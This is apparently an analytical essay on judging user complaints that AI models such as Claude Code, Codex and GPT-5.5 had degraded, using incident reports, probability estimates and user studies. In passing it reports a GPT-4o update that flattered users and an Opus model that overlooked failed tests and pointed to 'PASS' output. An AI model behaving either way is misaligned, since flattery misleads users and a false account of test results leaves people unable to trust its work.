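Readers can also mistake an unsatisfying answer for silence. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) claims that Anthropic was largely silent during the complaints of spring 2026 and "silently degraded" Claude Code for seven weeks. But Anthropic had announced the lower default effort, and Boris Cherny had discussed the complaints publicly. The company was silent about the reasoning bug for thirteen days after fixing it. The article also quotes Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive, whose observation that developers rarely interpret silence charitably is better supported.

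### Decoys, apologies and honest mistakes

A company could admit to a harmless bug to hide a decision to save money. Many users suspected this in April 2026. According to Nolan, Anthropic's report did little to stop speculation that the company was short of computing power and had been rationing it.

Some of that suspicion is reasonable. Suppose that before any complaints a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a bug and a separate 10% chance of a hidden cost cut, and that either would cause complaints but nothing else would. Once complaints arrive, the probability of a cost cut rises to

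0.10 / (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 36%

If the company then proves that a bug caused all the complaints, they are no longer a reason to suspect a cost cut, and the probability of one drops back to 10%. If the bug caused none of the complaints, the probability stays at 36%.

A reader can test whether an acknowledged fault is a decoy by checking whether it fits the complaints in its dates, symptoms and affected users. The stray Thai characters of August 2025 fit well because customers could find them in their own logs. The three causes in Anthropic's April 2026 report fit many complaints from March and April, but all of them began on or after March 4, so they can't explain the decline that Stella Laurenzo and Ben Vanik measured in February.

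The distinction between damaging and self-serving statements also applies to the evidence of a computing shortage. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power, but a competitor's sales leader would probably have liked to believe this anyway. Anthropic's statement to Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, is better evidence, though it also advertised the company's growth ahead of a share sale. Together, the two statements make a motive plausible but don't show that Anthropic acted on it.

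Companies may also apologise for faults that don't exist because an apology calms people down. If they did this for 15% of false complaints and made a similar apology for 50% of true ones, the likelihood ratio would be 3.3, and belief in a complaint would rise from 30% to 59% instead of 90%. This is a good reason to discount apologies that name no fault, but a weaker reason to discount detailed reports, since inventing a bug with dates and version numbers would take the cooperation of many engineers, any of whom might later tell the truth.

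Compensation makes an apology more expensive. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage allowance in April 2026, when it was struggling to meet demand, and OpenAI promised Codex users the same in May. Anthropic's apology doesn't seem to have worked very well. Nolan quotes a customer who appreciated the report but didn't trust that Anthropic had resolved everything. Kennedy was glad that Anthropic was addressing the problem but called the month's delay "crummy".

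An honest denial based on poor tests is harder to deal with, because it weakens every denial, including the correct ones. A developer can restore much of a denial's value by publishing the test along with the result. Readers need to know how many runs the test used, how small a drop it could detect, and whether its requests passed through the same routing software and harness as a customer's. If a company compared 4,300 runs from before the complaints with 4,300 from after and found no difference, it would have good grounds for denying a drop of three points or more on those tasks, but not for denying a fault that appears only after an hour's pause, unless the test included such a pause.

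When a company reverses a denial, this shows that the denial was wrong, but not that the company was lying. Showing dishonesty requires evidence of what the company knew when it issued the denial. The date its engineers found the fault is more useful for this than the date the company announced it.

### What adds weight to a statement

The most useful details are those that would expose the company if they were false. Jethwa's standard is that a company should explain what changed, when it changed, who was affected and what it is doing to prevent a recurrence. The last of these is valuable to customers but is a promise about the future, so it adds little to the evidence about what happened. The details below add more:

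| Detail | How it helps outsiders | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | They can compare them with their own logs and complaints | Anthropic's dates for the stray characters in 2025 |
| Version numbers | They can install the old and new versions and run both | Anthropic's fix for the reasoning bug in Claude Code 2.1.101 |
| Share of requests or users affected | They can judge whether the fault was big enough to explain the complaints | OpenAI's upper limit of 0.25% of Codex sessions for the language-switching bug |
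| A fault that others can reproduce | They don't have to trust the company about the mechanism | The program Anthropic sent to compiler engineers in 2025 |
| A rollback followed by measured recovery | They can see whether removing the suspected cause restored quality | OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in 2025 but published no before-and-after scores |

Version numbers are less useful if part of the fault was on the company's servers.

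The recovery must be measured, because impressions tend to improve after any repair. Complaints peak after an unusually bad week, and the next week is normally better even if nobody changes anything. A convincing test would run the same tasks with the suspected change on, off and on again, and show that quality falls, recovers and falls again, each time by more than the margin of error. Anthropic tested Claude Code's system prompt line by line in a similar way.

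Several details from the same report shouldn't each count as separate evidence, because if a company's engineers have misunderstood a fault, the dates, extent and cause they give may all be wrong. Ten news articles about one announcement are still one piece of evidence. A customer's own logs are largely independent of the company's account, so a match between the two is stronger evidence than more detail from the company.

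A company's statement is also stronger evidence when the company may have to pay if it is false, because the company then has a reason to check it first. The State of AI makes this argument about Anthropic's prospectus, where the company can be held liable for how it describes risks to investors. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes the prospectus's warning that flaws in current models could spread to later ones in ways that "may be difficult to detect or remediate".

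That warning is about faults passing from one generation of models to the next, and it doesn't confirm a drop in the quality of any product that people were already using. A company takes a greater legal risk by leaving a danger out of a prospectus than by including it, so its lawyers will list dangers that have never materialised. But a company that tells investors that flaws in its models may be hard to detect can't expect customers to accept a denial such as "we found nothing" as proof that nothing was wrong.

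Statements to customers may also carry legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds marketing materials, citing Axios's source. None of these reports mentions regressions, so the inquiry is not evidence that either company misled customers about quality.

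An investigation may affect how readers should treat a company's later statements. A company under investigation has more reason to avoid a false denial, which makes an explicit denial somewhat more credible. But it also has more reason to avoid a true admission that could be used against it. If its lawyers respond by approving fewer statements of any kind, silence will become more common whether or not anything is wrong. Silence will then be weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

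## What the confirmed cases show about users as detectors

In the confirmed cases, users were much better at noticing that a model had got worse than at judging how much worse or why. A user may therefore be right about a drop but wrong about its size or cause.

### Ten confirmed faults

The times in this table run from the day the fault began, except for Codex in 2025, where the start is unknown.

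| Fault and start | First report | Acknowledgement | Did users notice? | Did outsiders measure it? | Did users name the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 24, 2025 | Almost at once | 5 days or less | Yes | Examples only | The update, but not the reward signals |
| Claude misrouting, August 5, 2025 | Within days | 35 days | Probably | No | One near guess |
| Claude stray characters, August 25, 2025 | Not known | 4 days | Probably | No | No |
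| Claude compiler bug, August 26, 2025 | Not known | 14 days | Yes, in Opus 3 | No | One near guess |
| Codex compaction and language switching, 2025 | Start not known | 46 days after complaints grew | Yes | No | Compaction only |
| Claude Code harness fault, January 26, 2026 | Not known | 5 days or less | Unclear | Only a longer, borderline drop | No |
| Claude Code lower effort, March 4, 2026 | Soon after | 50 days | Yes | Not separately | Some did |
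| Claude Code reasoning bug, March 26, 2026 | Not known | 28 days | Yes | Not separately | No |
| Claude Code word limits, April 16, 2026 | Not known | 7 days | Unclear | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, about May 14, 2026 | Within a day | 2 days | Yes | Only after the fix | OpenAI never named it |

Users clearly noticed six of these faults and probably noticed two more, but they weren't always first. Before GPT-4o's release, some of OpenAI's testers had felt that it was off, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort. Anthropic itself also discovered the effect of the word limits. Users seem to have noticed before the developer in about half the cases.

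The timing is clearest for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's Codex lead dated the drop to roughly the 48 hours before his May 16 post, which puts its start at about 18:00 UTC on May 14. According to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices, the company was already investigating users' reports at 16:11 UTC on May 15, so users had noticed within about 22 hours. OpenAI applied a mitigation about eight hours later.

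The early reports of August 2025 are weaker evidence that users can detect a fault. Anthropic was misrouting only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at the time, and people complain about Claude in most months. Some of these complaints may have been false alarms that coincided with a real fault.

No outsider is known to have measured the effect of any of these faults separately. The month-long decline MarginLab reported was too large for a three-day fault to explain, and Ben Vanik's audit of Claude Code covered a period when his model, his work and the product all changed. TrustedSec didn't publish enough for anyone to check its figure of 47%.

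Users usually blamed something the developer never confirmed, most often a deliberate decision to save computing power. Symptoms are a poor guide to causes, since a coding assistant that forgets its plan may have worse weights, less room for the conversation or a harness that deletes its reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that symptoms in spring 2026 varied with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on, so users who compared notes were often describing different faults. Some complaints even suggested the opposite of the change the developer had made. Anthropic had instructed Opus 4.7 to write less, which hurt its coding, but AI Scroll describes a growing number of Reddit threads complaining that the model wrote too much.

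Users were better at identifying the cause of a decline when the company had made it visible to them. Tibo reports that early feedback about Codex correctly focused on compaction, which users can start themselves with a command. Altman had announced the GPT-4o update that users blamed. Claude Code users who asked for high effort back had seen a dialog about the new default.

### What the list leaves out

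The table doesn't show that users notice about 80% of all regressions, because it includes only confirmed cases. Suppose developers cause 40 regressions in a year, users complain loudly about ten of them, and the developers investigate and confirm only those ten. Users would have noticed all ten confirmed regressions but missed three-quarters of the total.

Regressions that nobody notices rarely become public. Anthropic disclosed its December 2024 token-dropping bug only because the patch for it had been hiding another bug. OpenAI found the weaker machines behind Codex only because users had complained about Codex in general. Chauvin and colleagues asked companies about suspected changes, and none would say whether customers had received worse answers.

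False alarms also often go unrecorded. Users who complain online and later decide the model is fine seldom correct their posts, and a developer that investigates and finds nothing has little reason to publish a report. Willison wrote in August 2025 that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. That may be right, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many do.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

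Two numbers describe how well complaints work as an alarm. The hit rate is the share of real regressions that set off a wave of complaints. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without a regression in which complaints break out anyway. Someone reading a wave of complaints wants to know a different number, the share of waves that are true, and this also depends on how common regressions are:

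share of waves that are true = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of weeks with a real regression, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a product has a real regression in 10% of weeks, and users complain in 80% of those weeks and 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 weeks, users would complain in 80 of the 100 with a regression and 135 of the 900 without one. Although users would catch most regressions, only 80 of the 215 weeks with complaints, or 37%, would have one.

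A week without complaints is more informative. Users don't complain in 785 of the 1,000 weeks, and only 20 of those (2.5%) contain a regression.

These figures are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. With the hit rate still at 80%, the share of true waves would be:

| Weeks with a regression | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 15% | False-alarm rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
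| 5% | 46% | 22% | 8% |
| 10% | 64% | 37% | 15% |
| 30% | 87% | 70% | 41% |

A false-alarm rate of 50% may be realistic. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected complaints from one week in late August 2026 about Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude. The site documents AI's downsides, so it looks for such posts, and several of these were about prices, usage limits or a retired model instead of worse answers. But if people complain about a popular model every week, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%, and only an unusual increase in complaints would be evidence that the model got worse.

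Anthropic has the records to estimate something close to these rates for individual users. In August and September 2025, its servers misrouted at least one message from about 30% of Claude Code users. Comparing how often those users and the other 70% complained would show whether complaints tracked the fault or mostly had other causes. Anthropic hasn't published this comparison.

### Blinded experiments

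*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice when the model behind a product changes. The product was a face-recognition search, not a chatbot. Each of the 252 participants did eight searches for matches to old portraits, mostly of American Civil War soldiers. For each search, the software randomly used either a 2017 model or a better one from 2021. Starting with the second search, participants said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous one.

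The two models behaved very differently. The old one returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and participants could see the number. Yet they were right in only 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons:

| What happened | Participants who said the model had changed |
|---|---|
| The model changed | 57.0% |
| The model stayed the same | 61.6% |

Participants answered "different" about 59% of the time overall, and their hit rate was slightly lower than their false-alarm rate. Random guessing with the same preference for "different" would have been about as accurate. Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at identifying a change than at noticing that nothing had changed, but this reflects the preference for answering "different".

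Participants, who did not know which model they were using, gave the new one an average accuracy rating of 33.6 and the old one 18.3, on a scale from −100 to 100. The averages showed a difference in quality even though individual participants could not recognise that the model had changed. A developer might therefore learn more from thousands of routine ratings than from asking users whether the model has changed.

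Participants saw a different portrait in almost every search, which made comparison hard. Someone who repeats the same task might do better, but most people who use a chatbot at work also face a new task each time.

Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of a photo-identification website to keep diaries for two weeks while switching between the two models. The users chose the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Although they knew when they were switching, they disagreed about how the models differed. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another trusted the old one to take in a wider range of features. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

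Expectations can also change how users judge an unchanged model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models for three tasks, such as writing a job application message. First, participants read a description of their model that was accurate, made it sound better than it was, or made it sound worse. Some people using GPT-3.5 believed they had GPT-5.

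The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the description, but participants' opinions followed their expectations. On two questionnaires, changes in their opinions correlated at 0.47 and 0.50 with whether the model had met those expectations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations between met expectations and the quality of their work were −0.01 and 0.11. These last two figures may be too low because GPT-5 graded the work and its grades agreed only weakly with those of human judges, and random grading errors would hide part of any real relationship.

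People who had read an inflated description of the model lowered their opinion of it after using it, which may help explain why complaints follow launches. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected Hacker News comments from September 1, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and the day after. Users had hardly had time to learn how to use the new model well, but paying users were already calling it a step backwards, while others defended it.

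No published blinded experiment seems to have tested the most relevant situation, in which people use a chatbot every day and someone secretly makes it worse. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o came close, but the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

### When complaints are not independent

A thousand complaints would be strong evidence if each person had judged the model alone. Usually they have read each other's posts. Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap reduces the value of a sample:

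effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of complaints and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. If r is 0.1, a hundred complaints are worth about nine independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten. However many more people joined in, the effective number would never exceed ten.

Shared threads and news stories create this correlation. Android Authority ran its Gemini poll after publishing an open thread about Reddit complaints that Gemini was getting "dumber", so many of Walker's voters had probably read the complaints before voting. Even a confirmed fault may prompt false reports. OpenAI finished repairing GPT-5.5 in Codex on May 17, 2026, and AI Scroll describes a new wave of complaints four days later about repeated wrong edits, invented file paths, worse code and allowances that ran out too fast. These users may have found another fault,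 but they had also just learned that such faults were real, which gave them a reason to look for one.

A rival's launch can have a similar effect because it gives users something better to compare with. Willison (2025) noted that Claude's faults in August 2025 coincided with the rollout of GPT-5, which he considered the first truly competitive model for writing code in over a year. Claude would have seemed worse to some people that month even if its servers had worked perfectly.

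These influences are hard to separate in the surge of complaints on August 29, 2025. Anthropic made the load-balancing change that greatly worsened the misrouting that day, and users may have noticed the effect. But new usage limits had begun the day before, and Anthropic published its first notice about Opus 4.1 on the 29th. Either could also have increased complaints.

Researchers who study drug side effects have measured the influence of publicity. In 2017, New Zealand's government drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The following year, newspapers and then television reported that some patients were having bad reactions. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports that reached the national monitoring centre:

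| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Five months before the coverage | 6 |
| During the newspaper stories | 25.5 |
| During the television stories | 79.25 |

Reports returned to about their original level between the two rounds of coverage and again afterwards. Patients took the same pill throughout, so a change in the drug can't explain the pattern. MacKrill and colleagues attribute it to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a treatment to harm them feel worse or blame it for ordinary symptoms. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24, while reports of dizziness, which the bulletins had not mentioned, rose from 0.2 to 7.

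A change in appearance can be enough to make users suspicious. *The Nocebo Effect*, a review, reports that New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects from the thyroid drug Eltroxin in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the manufacturer changed the tablet's inactive ingredients, which altered its colour, size and taste. The active ingredient stayed the same. Claude Code changed in a comparable way in March 2026, when Anthropic hid the model's thinking. Anthropic maintained that this affected only the display, but it gave users a visible reason to suspect that Claude was thinking less. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also made real changes to Claude Code that month.

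A complaint made after publicity can still be true, because publicity may simply prompt people to report a problem they already had. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* cites an estimate that only about 6% of adverse events are reported to databases like the US Food and Drug Administration's. If New Zealand's rate was similar, the 13-fold increase in venlafaxine reports could mean that patients had started reporting nearly 80% of the reactions they were already having. That seems unlikely, but the report counts alone can't rule it out.

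Failing to find a cause also doesn't prove that people imagined their symptoms. In France in 2017, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, most of them from a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites a review that found no pharmacological explanation. Claude Code also had real faults that Anthropic couldn't reproduce at first.

The hydroxychloroquine study suggests a way to distinguish reports of a real problem from reports prompted by publicity. The drug received heavy publicity during the COVID-19 pandemic, but hardly anyone had linked it to pemphigus, a rare blistering disease, so publicity was less likely to explain an increase in reports of pemphigus. Similarly, a user who reports an unusual symptom nobody else has mentioned, such as a Thai word in an English answer, gives better evidence than the hundredth user to call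 a model lazy.

Complaint counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people use the product. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* warns that a side-effect database can't give the true rate of a reaction because nobody knows how many people took the drug. The number of people using an AI product is also hard to know from outside. Tibo noted in October 2025 that more people were using Codex, and using it more often. If the number of users doubles and 1% are still unhappy, complaints double even if the model hasn't got worse.

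### What users catch that tests miss

Users have a great advantage over a test suite because their work is more varied. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 2,000. It has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 test runs, and engineers would probably dismiss a single failure as bad luck. A million conversations a day would include about 500 examples. If the fault needs a condition that the tests never create, such as an hour's pause mid-session, it won't appear however many times they are run.

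Anthropic's usual checks missed the faults of 2025 and initially missed those of 2026. OpenAI's checks gave no clear warning about the version of GPT-4o that flattered users or the small faults in Codex.

Anthropic credited "detailed community reports" with helping it identify and isolate the bugs of 2025. This is more credible than the thanks companies give customers out of courtesy, because Anthropic was also admitting that outsiders had supplied something its own tests had not.

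So a developer can reasonably treat a wave of complaints as a reason to investigate even if most waves are false. In the example above, a company that investigated all 215 waves would waste its time on 135 of them but find 80 regressions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work an investigation takes and how much harm a missed regression would do. A customer who switches to another product has to go through the move whether or not the regression is real, and a 37% chance that it is real may not justify the effort.

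### Which reports deserve the most trust

The best reports come from people who repeated the same task on a fixed model version, saved the results, ran a control and can say when the change began. A control is something that should change only if the fault is on the user's side.

Suppose a company uses a dated snapshot of a model to extract details from invoices. Every Monday it sends the same 200 invoices to that snapshot and to a competitor's model, and saves the answers. Normally about four of the snapshot's answers are unusable. On March 10 the number jumps to 18, while the competitor's results don't change. The increase is unlikely to be chance, and the competitor's unchanged results make a fault in the company's own software less likely. The model's developer can then check what it released in the previous week. Two hundred requests are enough because the failure is normally rare, whereas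 a test that the model fails half the time would need far more.

Most complaints contain much less. In the OpenAI forum thread *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, another user had to ask which GPT-5 model the complaint was about, since the Codex app offered five. That user had seen no drop and asked for examples. Even a good description of a single occasion can't show a regression. The AI Downside quotes a user who watched an Opus model run a set of tests, search the output for "PASS" and overlook the tests that had failed. The mistake is clear and serious, but the user would also need to know how often the model used to make it.

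In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, OpenAI's support staff asked users to reproduce the problem in a new chat, copy the session's identifier and send it with details and examples. A new chat removes the effects of a long conversation, and the identifier lets an engineer find the exact request. These steps help OpenAI diagnose a fault, but other users can't use the identifier to check the report because only OpenAI can look it up.

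In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports that Claude Code's pass rate on a coding benchmark had fallen to about 52%, from a baseline of 65% for Opus 4.7. Brown measures carefully, giving each model version its own baseline, dating the decline to the previous week and tracking Codex on the same benchmark as a possible control. But the article doesn't give the number of tasks per day or Codex's score for that week. If the 52% came from a single day's test of 50 tasks, the fall would be about as large as the margin of error. Brown suggests quantization, routing or heavy load as the cause but gives no evidence for any of them. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, and so benefits when customers believe that models get worse without warning.
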